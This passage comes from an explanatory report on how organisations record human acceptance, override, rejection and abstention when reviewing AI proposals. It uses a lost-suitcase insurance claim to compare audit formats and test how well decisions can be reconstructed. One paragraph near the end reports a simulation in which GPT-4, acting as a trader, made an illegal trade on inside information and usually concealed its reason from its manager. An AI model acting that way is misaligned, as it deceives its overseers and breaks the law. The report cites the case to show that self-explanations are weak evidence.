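
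A drug factory in the same set of examples keeps a better record. Air pressure in a sterile unit drops for six minutes while the unit is filling a batch, and eight hours later the responsible official approves the batch for release. In the approval, the official gives the cause of the drop, states that it did not affect the product, refers to a plan for preventing another, and specifies that the signature means release. An inspector could check each statement against the factory's other records.

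Nothing in CHAP seems to make such detail compulsory. The signed approval from the creative agency's client, for example, contains no reason.

For the insurer, a list of boxes to tick would add little, because a handler can tick "checked deduction for wear" as quickly as "accept". A short finding is more informative. If the form asks how old the suitcase was and where that information came from, the handler has to commit to something that a later reader can compare with the file. The question may also catch the error in time, since a handler who looks for the age will probably find the receipt. An accept record could read:

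| Accept | |
|---|---|
| Final result | Pay 420 pounds, as proposed |
| Finding on wear | Suitcase about four years old |
| Source of the finding | The AI system's summary |
| Finding on excess | 100 pounds, from the policy schedule |

This record makes the traveller's complaint easy to investigate because it shows that the handler relied on the summary for the suitcase's age, which the receipt contradicts. If the handler had recorded only "accept", the insurer would know only that somebody had approved the wrong amount.

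An accept record should be used only when the AI's proposal becomes final unchanged. Shahid and colleagues break this rule in one of their examples. A financial adviser sends an approval whose reason says that she accepted the AI's proposal "with one adjustment", cutting the emerging-markets share from 12 to 9 percent. That is an override, and anyone counting overrides by message type would miss it.

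### Override: the original, the change, the result and the reason

An insurer that stores only the final 500 pounds cannot tell how the handler reached that figure. The handler may have removed the 80-pound deduction for wear, or removed the 100-pound excess by mistake and raised the deduction for wear to 100 pounds. The record therefore has to contain the original amount, the change, the result and the reason.

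CHAP's override record should contain a snapshot of the original, a list of changes, the resulting version, the reviewer, a rationale, tags, the policies that applied and the time. The list of changes uses JSON Patch, a standard format for edits such as "replace the value at this location with this one". A JSON Patch replacement contains the new value but not the old one, so a reader needs the snapshot to see what the reviewer changed.

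CHAP also distinguishes a record from the thing it is about. Each version of a settlement has its own identifier and can have a second one derived from its content hash. A third, the *logical ID*, stays the same through all revisions. In the insurance case, the 420-pound proposal and the handler's 500-pound version would share a logical ID but have different hashes, so the insurer could find every version without mistaking one for another.

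The most unusual field is a flag named *intent_preserved*, which is true if the reviewer expressed the same decision better and false if the reviewer substituted a different one. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a law firm partner who replaces a liability cap of 12 months' fees with one of 24 months' fees and sets the flag to false. They argue that the two kinds of override call for different repairs. Many refinements suggest that the AI system reaches the right decisions but words them badly, while many substitutions suggest that its decisions are wrong.

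That is only useful if reviewers apply the flag consistently, and CHAP does not define where refinement ends. In another example, a support worker softens the tone of a reply to a customer whose order arrived broken, and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. The flag is true, although the customer may now receive money that the draft did not mention. Another reviewer could reasonably have set it to false. Changing 420 pounds to 500 pounds is just as debatable, since the insurer pays the claim either way. An insurer could settle this with a rule that the flag is false whenever the amount changes.

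| Override | |
|---|---|
| Original | Pay 420 pounds |
| Change | Deduction for wear: from 80 pounds to 0 |
| Final result | Pay 500 pounds |
| Same decision? | No, the amount changed |
| Reason code | Wrong age of item |
| Reason in words | Receipt dated 4 May; airline lost the suitcase on 11 May |

The override record shows the handler's judgment, which can be wrong. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating overrides as correct answers, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or in a hurry. If the insurer trains its next model on these corrections, the model may reproduce the handlers' mistakes.

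### Reject: the defect and what happens next

After a rejection, somebody has to assess the claim again. If the record contains only the word "rejected", the AI system may well produce the same 420 pounds from the same inputs, and the next handler will not know why the first proposal was wrong.

Shahid and colleagues give a software example of a useful reason for rejecting AI output. An AI reviewer flags line 47 of a program as vulnerable to a database attack. A programmer rejects the warning under the category "false positive" and explains that the AI misread the code, which already passes the value to the database safely. With these records, a security team could later count rejections by category and read the explanations to check whether programmers had dismissed any real dangers.

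The programmer's rejection needs no next step, because the warning simply goes away. The insurance claim does not go away, so its record also has to name the next step and a person responsible for it. The defect needs to be specific enough for that person to correct it:

| Reject | |
|---|---|
| Final result | None |
| Defect | The AI system applied a policy that expired on 31 March; the loss was on 11 May |
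| Next step | New assessment under the current policy |
| Responsible | Handler 31, by 12 June |

A reject record should also distinguish an error from a lack of evidence. If the handler sends the claim back only because the airline's report is missing, counting that as an AI error would make the system look worse than it is, and retraining would not supply the report.

### Abstain: the ground, the remedy and the new owner

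An abstention record needs to state the ground for abstaining because different grounds need different remedies. If evidence is missing, someone has to get it. If the handler lacks the competence to value an antique watch, the claim needs a specialist. If the handler knows the claimant, a competent colleague with no connection to the claimant has to take over.

CHAP treats abstention as a separate event from approvals, rejections and overrides. The participant gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit of authority, and the Coordinator records it and escalates the case to a suitable person or group. In the worked example, an AI agent abstains, and the categories seem to suit an agent better than a person. None of them covers a conflict of interest ("policy conflict" presumably refers to rules that contradict each other), so an insurer would have to add its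 own category for the neighbour.

| Abstain | |
|---|---|
| Final result | None; the 420-pound proposal is still pending |
| Ground | Conflict of interest |
| What would allow a decision | A handler with no connection to the claimant |
| Now with | Handler 23, since 10:04 |
| Answer due | 17:00 today |

This record deliberately omits the abstaining handler's opinion of the amount. The colleague would read a remark such as "420 looks fine to me" before forming a view, so the neighbour's opinion would still carry some weight in the decision. If a handler instead abstains because evidence is missing, the colleague needs to know exactly what is missing and whether anyone has asked for it.

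Recording the new owner's name prevents a common failure in which someone thinks they have passed on a case that nobody thinks they have received. It is safer for the software to log the transfer when the colleague accepts the case, and to keep the first handler or a supervisor responsible until then.

### Acceptance without a reviewer in DES

DES stores each decision as a single structured record with six groups of fields for the inputs, the logic, links to other systems, quality indicators, any human override, and the time with a chain of hashes. Solozobov compared the contents of the schema with those of more than 25 existing formats and concluded that only DES covered all of machine learning, rules, links between systems and governance. The comparison does not establish how well any of the formats works in an organisation.

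Only ten fields are compulsory in every record:

- the version of the schema
- an identifier for the decision
- the type of decision
- the type of logic, such as rules, machine learning or a human decision
- the output
- whether an override occurred
- the time
- a sequence number
- the hashes that link the record to the previous one
- the level of detail, or *evidence tier*

If an override occurred, the record must also contain the original output, the replacement, the time of the override, the person who made it (whom DES calls the *actor*) and a rationale. If the logic type is "human decision", the actor and rationale are compulsory even without an override. These rules apply at every evidence tier, so an organisation cannot avoid them by choosing the shortest record.

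Now suppose the AI system proposes 420 pounds and the handler accepts. The insurer stores a record with the logic type "machine learning", an output of 420 pounds and "false" for the override. The record needs an identifier, a time and the other technical fields, but no name. The fuller tiers add requirements about the model and the level of risk, but none about a reviewer. DES therefore doesn't require an organisation to record who accepted a model's output, or even that anyone accepted it.

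Solozobov's *Decision Event Schema*, the software's documentation, includes a "minimal valid event" in which the output is "approve", no override occurred, and the record contains no person. The example uses rule-based logic instead of a trained model, but the same validation rules apply to both.

Because of this gap, an insurer could not use minimal DES records to prove that it had a gate. The records of a payment approved by a handler and one sent automatically would differ only in their identifiers, times and hashes. If the traveller complained, the records would not show the insurer whom to ask.

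The gap also makes the override rate impossible to calculate. Suppose the insurer pays 900 claims automatically and sends 100 to handlers, who override 10. The override rate is the share of reviewed candidates that handlers override, so here it is 10 percent. The minimal records don't show which 100 of the 1,000 decisions were reviewed, so an analyst would divide by all 1,000 and get 1 percent.

The design paper's rules close "the anonymous-override loophole", as it claims, but they still allow anonymous acceptance, which is where rubber-stamping happens. They also don't require a record of how long a person took to accept an output, because the field for time taken belongs to the override group.

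An insurer could close the gap in three ways without changing the schema. One is to fill in the actor voluntarily, since DES forbids only the original output, the replacement and the time of override when no override occurred. This would record the handler's name but not when they made the decision.

Alternatively, the insurer could record the acceptance as an override of type "approval", which is one of the listed override types, along with rejection, modification, escalation and deferral. It would enter 420 pounds as both the original and the replacement. This would make the actor and rationale compulsory, but anyone counting overrides would have to exclude the approvals.

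The cleanest solution is to store two linked records, because producing a proposal and making it final are separate events at a gate. The AI system's record contains the proposal, and a second record, with the logic type "human decision", contains the handler's acceptance. The second record must name the handler, give a reason and link to the first record to identify the accepted proposal. The insurer would have to require this itself, because DES accepts the single anonymous record as valid.

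Other formats make the distinction directly. Docker's *Audit record reference*, which describes the logs of a product that confines AI agents and other software, defines one value for actions that Docker itself allowed and another for approved consent requests. In CHAP, every approval is a message from a named participant, so the log contains no approval for a candidate that nobody reviewed.

DES is also awkward for rejections and deferrals, which produce no result to enter in its compulsory replacement field. The insurer would need an agreed placeholder, such as "no result". Otherwise, some staff might enter "0 pounds", which would look like a refusal of the claim.

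In other respects, DES is stricter or more detailed than CHAP. It requires a reason for an override, while CHAP's description uses only the weaker word "should". It also has fields for the model's confidence, the completeness of the data and the age of the oldest input. Solozobov applied the schema to four past failures, including Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 and the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. He judged that the decision-quality fields could not have been filled in for any of them. Knight Capital's trading was too fast for a human override. In the Uber case, the record included the safety driver's role, but this was not enough.

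In a later paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) acknowledges that records alone, however complete, cannot show whether an override was substantive or a formality. He also points out that many systems store enough to rerun a decision and get the same output, but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. For example, rerunning the claim might produce 420 pounds every time without showing whether anyone should have approved it.

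### Two formats with shorter answers

HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification from a health data standards organisation, defines how a patient record system requests advice from outside services and displays it on a "card". Version 2.0.1, the current published version, also defines the feedback the record system can send back. Each item of feedback contains the card's identifier, the time and an outcome, either "accepted" or "overridden". An accepted item lists the suggestions the clinician accepted. An overridden item may include a reason code, a comment or both.

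With only two outcomes, the format cannot record overriding, rejecting and abstaining separately. A doctor who prescribes a different dose, one who sends the advice back as faulty and one who leaves the decision to a specialist would all appear as "overridden", and only an optional reason could separate them. If a clinician ignores a card completely, the service receives nothing, so ignoring a card is at least not recorded as refusing it. HL7 explains that the clinician may still act on the card later.

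A record that a clinician accepted a suggestion may not show what the clinician did next. In a discussion among developers, Strickland (2021, *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*) pointed out that the feedback contained only the accepted suggestion's identifier and asked for a way to report the clinician's subsequent action. The published version still has no field for this. The same problem arose with the kidney disease alert, where physicians "accepted" many blood tests that they never signed.

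The feedback has no field for an amended result or for the reviewer, although the service may be able to work out whose session led to the card. The draft of version 3, in HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, keeps the two outcomes and adds neither field. It requires any override reason to contain a code or a comment, so software could not send an empty reason.

These omissions matter less if the hospital keeps its own decision record. Feedback exists to help a service improve its advice, which doesn't require every doctor's name. In an earlier discussion, *Override* (Rhodes and Lyle, 2019), Rhodes explained that how a hospital stores overrides was up to the people who build its systems. Lyle wanted to record the advice, its importance, who received it and when, and the reason for overriding it. That list is much closer to a full decision record than the feedback is.

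Model Context Protocol (2025) specifies MCP, a standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Its *elicitation* feature lets a tool's server send a request, which the application shows to the user. The user can respond with one of three actions. "Accept" means the user approved and submitted the data, and "decline" means the user explicitly refused. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI*, describes "cancel" as dismissing the request without making a choice. The protocol is still developing, and under Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may ask for input while it is processing a request, using a form or a link to a web page.

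The separate "cancel" action is useful because closing a window does not count as a refusal. But "accept" means that the user submitted the form, not necessarily that they agreed with the proposal in it. A draft of the Model Context Protocol requires applications to let users review and change their entries before sending a form. If a form proposes 420 pounds in an editable field and the handler changes it to 500, the action is still "accept". An insurer that counted only actions would record this override as an acceptance. To detect the override, it would have to compare the submitted amount with the proposed one.

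"Decline" is also ambiguous, because the handler may be refusing the 420 pounds or refusing to answer the question. The insurer can avoid this problem by listing the four outcomes as choices on the form. A handler who abstains would then select "abstain" and submit the form. MCP would report "accept", but the response's content would contain the actual outcome.

The table below compares how the four formats would store the handler's decision. The MCP column assumes a form with an editable amount and no list of outcomes.

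| Handler's decision | CHAP | DES | CDS Hooks | MCP elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 420 pounds | Approval from a named participant | No override; name not required | "Accepted" | "Accept" |
| Override with 500 pounds | Override with the original, changes and result | Override of type "modification", with actor and reason | "Overridden"; no field for the 500 pounds | "Accept", with 500 pounds in the form |
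| Reject | Rejection, with a category and reason | Override of type "rejection", with a placeholder result | "Overridden" | "Decline" |
| Abstain | Abstention, with a category | Override of type "deferral" or "escalation", with a placeholder result | "Overridden" | "Decline", or "cancel" if the handler closes the form |

CHAP is the only one of the four formats that separates all the outcomes without extra rules, and the only one designed mainly for this purpose. More formats are being developed. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, an individual proposal by Sato, includes a package of evidence for outside regulators. An insurer that adopts any of these formats should test it by entering these four decisions and checking whether a colleague can tell them apart.

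### Reason codes and free text

A reason code is an entry from a fixed list, such as "wrong age of item". Codes are quick to enter and easy to count. In an invented example from Shahid and colleagues, a programmer rewrites an AI reviewer's comments for two months and tags each change. Of the 31 tagged as false alarms, 22 come from the same misunderstanding, which the programmer can correct in the AI's instructions. Finding this pattern in 31 separately worded comments would take longer.

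Codes can't record a reason that is missing from the list. The kidney disease alert had no code for leaving the decision to another doctor, so only typed comments such as "Not PCP" distinguished those abstentions from other overrides.

In CDS Hooks, the service that gives the advice also supplies the list of reasons for rejecting it. A company selling such a service has little incentive to include "the advice is wrong", and if it leaves that reason out, its statistics will never include it. HL7 does not prescribe a standard list, so two hospitals may use different codes for the same reason. The hospital or the insurer should be able to add codes, and should review the list whenever many people choose "other".

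Free text can include the details needed to check a reason. "Receipt dated 4 May; airline lost the suitcase on 11 May" points to two documents that a later reader can check, while the code "wrong age of item" doesn't identify the evidence. But free text takes longer to write, and a tired handler may type "agreed" or paste in the same sentence each time. People are also most likely to enter unnecessary private details in free text.

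For the insurer, a combination of codes and short written entries works best. An override or a reject gets a code and one sentence naming the document it was based on. An abstention usually needs only a code and the missing item, if there is one. An accept gets a short finding on the most doubtful part of the claim. The recorded reason may not be the handler's actual reason, but a later reader can test it if it is specific.

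### Reviewer time and privacy

Fuller records leave handlers less time to decide claims. If a handler decides 50 claims a day and each record takes an extra minute, the added work takes 50 minutes, more than a tenth of an eight-hour day. Shahid and colleagues warn that recording reviews in a structured form could overburden reviewers and encourage mechanical approval. The insurer should therefore have software fill in all available data and ask the handler only for the finding or the reason.

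How the effort is divided between outcomes matters as well as the total. If an override requires a typed explanation and an accept requires one click, the form favours accepting, and experiments suggest that such differences in effort change what people do. CDS Hooks avoids this problem by letting clinicians dismiss a card without giving a reason, but then the reason isn't recorded. Asking for one short entry after every outcome keeps the effort more even.

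Another option is to ask for more detail on some claims than on others, which DES allows through three evidence tiers. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* gives calculated, not measured, sizes of roughly 200 to 500 bytes, 2 to 5 kilobytes and 5 to 20 kilobytes per record. Small records make sense for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. At a human gate, storage is hardly a constraint, since 50 of the largest records a day come to about one megabyte. The shortest tier leaves out the inputs, so it could not show whether the receipt was on file.

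To limit the handler's work, the insurer could instead require detailed findings only on large claims and a random sample of the rest. The software should select the sample before the handler decides, because if the insurer required findings only after certain outcomes, handlers would soon learn which outcomes took less work.

Privacy limits what the record should contain. Many formats use an *append-only log*, where people can add entries but cannot alter past ones unnoticed. This prevents a handler from quietly improving a reason after a complaint arrives. In DES, later information goes into a new record that refers to the old one. The traveller's address and medical history should stay out of such a log, because the insurer may one day have to delete them. The law on logging and retention determines how long the insurer must keep the rest.

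Both formats therefore recommend keeping sensitive documents outside the log and storing only a reference and a hash. The insurer can then delete the receipt later without breaking the log. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy of the receipt was the one on screen, but could not read the receipt if no copy survived. If investigators may need the document, the insurer can instead store it encrypted and destroy the key when it has to erase the contents. Shahid and colleagues list the conflict between permanent logs and the right to erasure among CHAP's unsolved problems.

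Hashing also protects short entries less than it appears to. Anyone who has the plain hash of an amount between 0 and 600 pounds can hash every possible amount and see which one matches. The same applies to a date of birth.

Reviewers have a privacy interest too. In the law firm example, the partner gave as the reason for changing the contract that a junior colleague should have noticed the client's name, and a tag marks this as the junior's failure. Shahid and colleagues present a count of such tags as a useful guide to training. Each tagged entry is also a permanent criticism of an identifiable employee, in this case written by a senior colleague on a busy evening, with no reply from the junior on record. DES uses pseudonyms for reviewers by default, so analysts can study patterns without knowing names and authorised investigators can still find out who decided.

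The insurer can apply the same restraint to abstentions. The colleague who takes over the claim only needs to see "conflict of interest". A manager can keep the details, such as that the claimant lives next door to the handler or once had a relationship with them. If handlers had to enter such details in a log that many people can read, some would probably decide the claim themselves rather than abstain.

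## Tests of reconstruction: what a record lets a later reader establish

Two years after the insurer paid 420 pounds for the lost suitcase, the traveller takes the complaint to an outside investigator, who wants to know why the insurer deducted 80 pounds for wear. The investigator can *replay* the AI system by running it again on the same inputs. If it proposes 420 pounds again, the investigator learns that the system gives the same result, but nothing about the handler's part in the decision. The handler can't be replayed, because they now know about the complaint. Understanding the handler's part requires *reconstruction*, which means working out from records how and why a decision came about, including the human part.

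An investigator of a gate decision needs answers to six questions:

1. What did the AI system propose?
2. What could the reviewer see?
3. What did the reviewer change?
4. Who decided, and with what authority?
5. What reason did the reviewer give?
6. What would have happened otherwise?

Only the sixth question requires a replay. If the investigator adds the date on the suitcase receipt to the inputs and the system then proposes 500 pounds, the missing date probably caused the deduction. The investigator can still only guess what the handler would have done with a proposal of 500 pounds.

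### How much a replay establishes

The result of a replay depends on what the investigator holds fixed and what they compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists the input, model, prompts, tools and environment as conditions to fix. If the claims system looks up suitcase prices online, a rerun two years later will find different prices. The investigator can supply the old prices only if the insurer recorded them.

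Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs in which AI agents handled invented compliance alerts and faulty financial data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 percent. In one case, about a negative trade price, it chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool for escalating to a person only in the first. An investigator who compared only the decisions would have missed that call. Comparing only the tool calls can also miss differences, because another model called the same tools in the same order on three compliance cases but reached different decisions.

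Some of the matching decisions may come from repeated failures to answer. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered the last option on the list, which was "quarantine" for the data task. The logs do not distinguish these entries from decisions the model made.

One matching replay is also weak evidence of consistency. Suppose a system proposes 420 pounds nine times in ten and 500 pounds otherwise. Two independent runs will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Khatchadourian calculates that three runs will all agree 73 percent of the time and eight runs about 43 percent. The investigator should therefore run the claim many times.

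### Provenance: tracing a decision through its sources

Reconstructing a decision depends largely on knowing where each piece of information came from and where it went. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the "decision pipeline", meaning the inputs to a decision, its nature and its later effects. They argue that accountability often depends less on an algorithm's inner workings than on which organisations handled the data. People usually lose track of data once it passes from one organisation to another. In the insurance case, the loss report comes from the airline, and the insurer may pass the claim's outcome to a fraud database that other insurers consult. If the report contains the wrong date, a record that starts when the insurer receives it will not let an investigator trace the mistake to its source.

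People have to record these links at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, explains that without them an auditor can inspect only the current state of the data, not the history behind a past action. If the insurer's software rewrites a claim's summary whenever a document arrives, the investigator will read today's summary, which may mention a receipt that wasn't in the version the handler read.

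The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a general model for such histories called PROV. It has three kinds of element. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a proposal. An *activity* is something that happens over a period and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. The insurance decision makes a small graph:

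- The assessment (an activity) used the claim form, the list of contents and the airline's report.
- The assessment generated the proposal to pay 420 pounds (an entity).
- The review used the proposal, the AI system's summary and the policy schedule.
- The review generated the decision to accept, and the payment used that decision.
- The claims model (an agent) carried out the assessment. Handler 17 carried out the review on behalf of the insurer.

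The receipt is also an entity, but no activity in this graph used it. That is the most useful fact in the record for the traveller's complaint. It is reliable only if the insurer has defined "used" consistently. If the software counts every document it displays as used, the graph will link the receipt to the review even though the handler never opened it.

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, used provenance records to generate explanations of credit card and school place decisions. They developed the two scenarios with a credit rating agency and a local education authority. Developing each sentence of explanation took as little as two hours. They composed the sentences by conventional methods rather than with generative AI, because a legally required explanation must not mislead.

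Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, adds a check before anything enters the record. Every claim an AI system drafts must link to admissible evidence or carry the label "assumption", which requires human approval. An auditor can then trace a claim to its evidence, the model version that drafted it and the person who approved it. Moghaddam demonstrates the design with worked examples but does not measure how well auditors perform with it. Because the check does not establish that the linked evidence supports the claim, "The suitcase was about four years old" would pass if it linked to an approved but mistaken document.

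*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* points out that PROV also has no specific place for motives. An insurer can attach the handler's rationale to the graph as another document, but the graph cannot establish that the rationale led to the decision.

### Detecting later changes to the record

The investigator also needs to know whether anyone rewrote the record after the complaint arrived. In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 812 records that the handler took the suitcase's age from the AI system's summary. If a manager later changes "summary" to "receipt", the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 813.

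A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate the hash in entry 813 and in every entry after it. The insurer can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The manager cannot change the auditor's copy, so a rewritten chain will not match it. The copy also exposes the removal of entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain would still be consistent.

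A *digital signature* ties an entry to a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If only the handler holds the secret key, nobody else can produce the handler's signature. But if the insurer keeps every handler's secret key on one server, an administrator can sign for all of them. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* also describes a 1999 design by Schneier and Kelsey in which the log's secret keys keep changing. An intruder cannot alter entries from before the break-in without being detected, but can still delete entries or add false ones afterwards.

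These methods cannot show whether an entry is true. If the handler types "receipt checked" without opening the receipt, the hash chain preserves a false statement and the signature shows whose key signed it. The chain also cannot reveal an event the software never logged. The investigator can establish only that the entry existed in this form before the complaint, so nobody wrote it in response to the complaint.

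### Published tests

Researchers have run few tests of whether a later reader can reconstruct a decision, and the available ones mainly concern decisions made by software. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes software that receives a goal, removes the options that break a policy, ranks the rest, selects one and stores the choice in a "decision artifact". Chernov compared these artifacts with the log of an admission controller, which receives one proposed change to a computer system and admits or refuses it. The test covered ten decisions, using policies and examples from a public library, and Chernov checked each record against six questions.

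| Chernov's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it refuse each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The artifacts contained answers to all six questions, and the log contained answers to two. Chernov wrote both the questions and the artifact format, and two of the questions concern alternatives that an admission controller never receives. The result shows that the artifact contains what it was meant to contain, but not that answering all six questions is enough for an investigator. The prototype's artifacts contained all six answers even though the prototype stored only three of its seven planned contents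 in full and nothing about the circumstances at the time of the decision.

Chernov also re-derived the selection from the artifact alone and succeeded in all 10 cases. The check picks the highest-ranked option that passed the policies and compares it with the recorded choice. It would detect a choice that did not follow from the recorded results, but not a mistake in those results. In the example Chernov prints, the rationale consists of the selected option's name and score. An insurance record with such a rationale would read "420 pounds, highest score". Human review is outside the design's aims, and none of the six questions covers what a reviewer saw.

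A fairer test would use questions from people who did not design the record. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of audits of generative AI, four industry practitioners read earlier audit records and wrote down their questions before seeing the dashboard meant to answer them.

The arrangement of a record can matter as much as its contents. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tests software in which AI agents develop trading strategies. The researchers gave a language model 44 records of past runs and asked it for the exact location and hash of particular pieces of evidence. The model found all the evidence when the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, 43.2 percent when the same files were unorganised, and 27.6 percent when it had only the final files. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the other two versions.

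The auditor in this test was an AI system with a limited number of lookups, so a patient person might do better with unorganised files. The replays reran the calculations but took the AI judge's approval from the saved record, so they did not repeat the judgement at the gate. An insurer that replayed a human decision this way could confirm that an approval of 420 pounds led to a payment of 420 pounds, but would not learn whether the approval was sensible.

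Another test uses a formula instead of a reader. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, defines reconstructability as whether an independent engineer could determine what a robot did, what alternatives it considered and why it chose as it did. The formula multiplies three values, one for each of these items, scored 1 if the log contains the item and 0 if it does not. A nonsensical rationale would therefore count as much as an accurate one. Temel reports a score of 98.1 percent over 500 simulated decisions, with some logging faults introduced deliberately. The paper also lists 23 records as not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4 percent. Temel estimated the figures for competing methods from their design without running them, and no engineer tried to reconstruct any decisions.

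Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed research on AI trading agents and checked for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five, the closest recorded three, and human intervention was among the rarest elements. The coding is provisional, partly because they could read some studies only in summary. Even their invented example of a complete record shows only that the head of the trading desk approved an order, without the head's reason or what was on the screen.

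An insurer could test its own records without waiting for better research. It could record the screens during twenty decisions, then give someone from another team only the ordinary decision records. That person would answer the six questions at the start of this section, and the insurer would check the answers against the recordings. Unlike Temel's formula, this test would reveal entries that were present but wrong.

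### Stated reasons and actual causes

The reason a person gives for a decision may not be what caused it, which is the main objection to relying on rationales. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead supply a plausible cause, which may still be the real one.

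*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most swaps went unnoticed, and participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

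Recording the rationale immediately does not remove the problem, because participants in both experiments gave their reasons soon after choosing. It does prevent a handler from first giving reasons after seeing a faulty record. If a log wrongly shows that handler 17 rejected a claim, the handler may sincerely explain the rejection two years later, so the investigator should ask what the handler remembers before showing them the record. Neither experiment can establish how often gate records contain mistaken reasons, because the shoppers had no real difference to find and the participants with the photographs had little at stake, whereas a handler may have a dated receipt that shows which decision was right.

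An AI system's account of its own reasons has a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues discuss a simulation in which GPT-4 played a trader and received inside information. In most runs it made the illegal trade, and it usually then hid its reason from its manager. They rank such explanations lowest on their scale of evidence, alongside a company's statements about itself, which auditors call management representation. The scale then rises through internal logs, reruns and stress tests, and inspection of the model to outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement. In their example of a complete record, the rationale is the only field that relies on the agent's own account.

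The ranking also applies to the insurance claim. The AI system's remark that the suitcase "shows normal wear for its age" would rank at the bottom, and the shop's record of the sale would rank near the top. The handler's rationale is also a claim to test.

### What a log can hold about a neural network

If the insurer's software takes the 80-pound deduction from a table of ages and percentages, the record can name the row the software used. If a neural network produces the figure, there may be no such row. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* concedes that logging cannot capture a neural network's reasoning, because the network does not keep separate representations of the alternatives it considered or the rules it applied. A DES record can therefore show the input, the output and the limits within which the model was allowed to operate, but not how the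 network got from the input to the output.

Solozobov compares how much of DES different systems can fill. A system that follows fixed rules fills five of the six groups of fields by design. A mixture of rules and trained models fills some of them, and a trained model alone fills very little. Systems of several AI agents that delegate work to each other fill no group completely, because the decision is spread over many steps and organisations. Solozobov based these ratings on analysis, not on measurements of working systems.

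Changing the network's inputs is more informative than asking it to explain itself, since the explanation is another output and does not fill the gap. If the deduction disappears whenever the receipt's date is present, the date affects the result, whatever explanation the network generates. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, but an insurer using a supplier's model usually will not have the access this requires.

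### What a record can settle when the motive is uncertain

A record can still show what information was available and what the rules permitted, even if nobody can establish the motive. Suppose the handler had overridden the proposal, paid 500 pounds and cited a receipt dated a week before the loss. Even if the handler acted out of sympathy and looked for a reason afterwards, the receipt would justify the payment, and another handler could check it. For a single complaint, the investigator mostly needs to know whether the result was justified and whether the handler had the authority to decide.

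That answer is less satisfactory when the complaint is about motive. A handler might search for receipts only when the claimant has a familiar surname, and otherwise accept the deduction for wear. Every override would cite a genuine receipt, so no single record would look wrong. An investigator could detect the pattern only by comparing many similar claims, including those the handler left unchanged.

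The accuracy of the recorded facts also depends on how carefully people complete the record. Solozobov expects that staff will come to fill in required fields by habit, so the record will describe the official procedure more closely than the actual work. This is less of a problem for facts the software captures automatically, such as the opening of a document, than for statements the handler has to type.

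### The insurance decision two years later

Suppose the insurer's only entry on the claim is "approved, user 17, 10:42", and its bank statement shows a payment of 420 pounds. The investigator can establish that someone using account 17 approved the claim and that the insurer paid. The entry does not show whether the AI system proposed 420 pounds or the handler reduced a proposal of 500 pounds, whether 10:42 was the time of the click or of the payment, or whether the account's owner had authority to approve the amount. The receipt now in the file may have arrived after the approval. No model version was recorded, so the investigator cannot arrange a replay. The handler may be able to explain the deduction, but the investigator has no record from that day to check the explanation against.

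Now suppose the insurer kept a full record, a log of the documents the handler opened, and a working copy of claims model 3.2. The model proposed 420 pounds. Handler 17, who could approve up to 1,000 pounds, opened the file at 10:00 and accepted the proposal unchanged at 10:03. The payment system sent the money at 10:42. The receipt was available on the screen, and its hash matches that of the copy now in the file. The handler opened the summary and the policy schedule but not the receipt, and recorded the suitcase's age as "about four years old", citing the summary. The outside auditor's copy of that evening's hash matches the log, so nobody has altered these entries since.

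The investigator runs model 3.2 twenty times on the original inputs and gets 420 pounds each time. When the investigator types in the receipt's date, the model proposes 500 pounds each time. The model had evidently failed to read the date from a photograph of the receipt, and the handler had relied on the model's summary. The insurer owes the traveller 80 pounds and should look for other claims that model 3.2 assessed using photographed receipts.

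The record does not show why the handler left the receipt unopened. They may have been in a hurry, trusted the summary or not noticed the tab. If they had opened the receipt, they would probably have removed the deduction, but no rerun can confirm this.

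## Controlled experiments on people who review AI output

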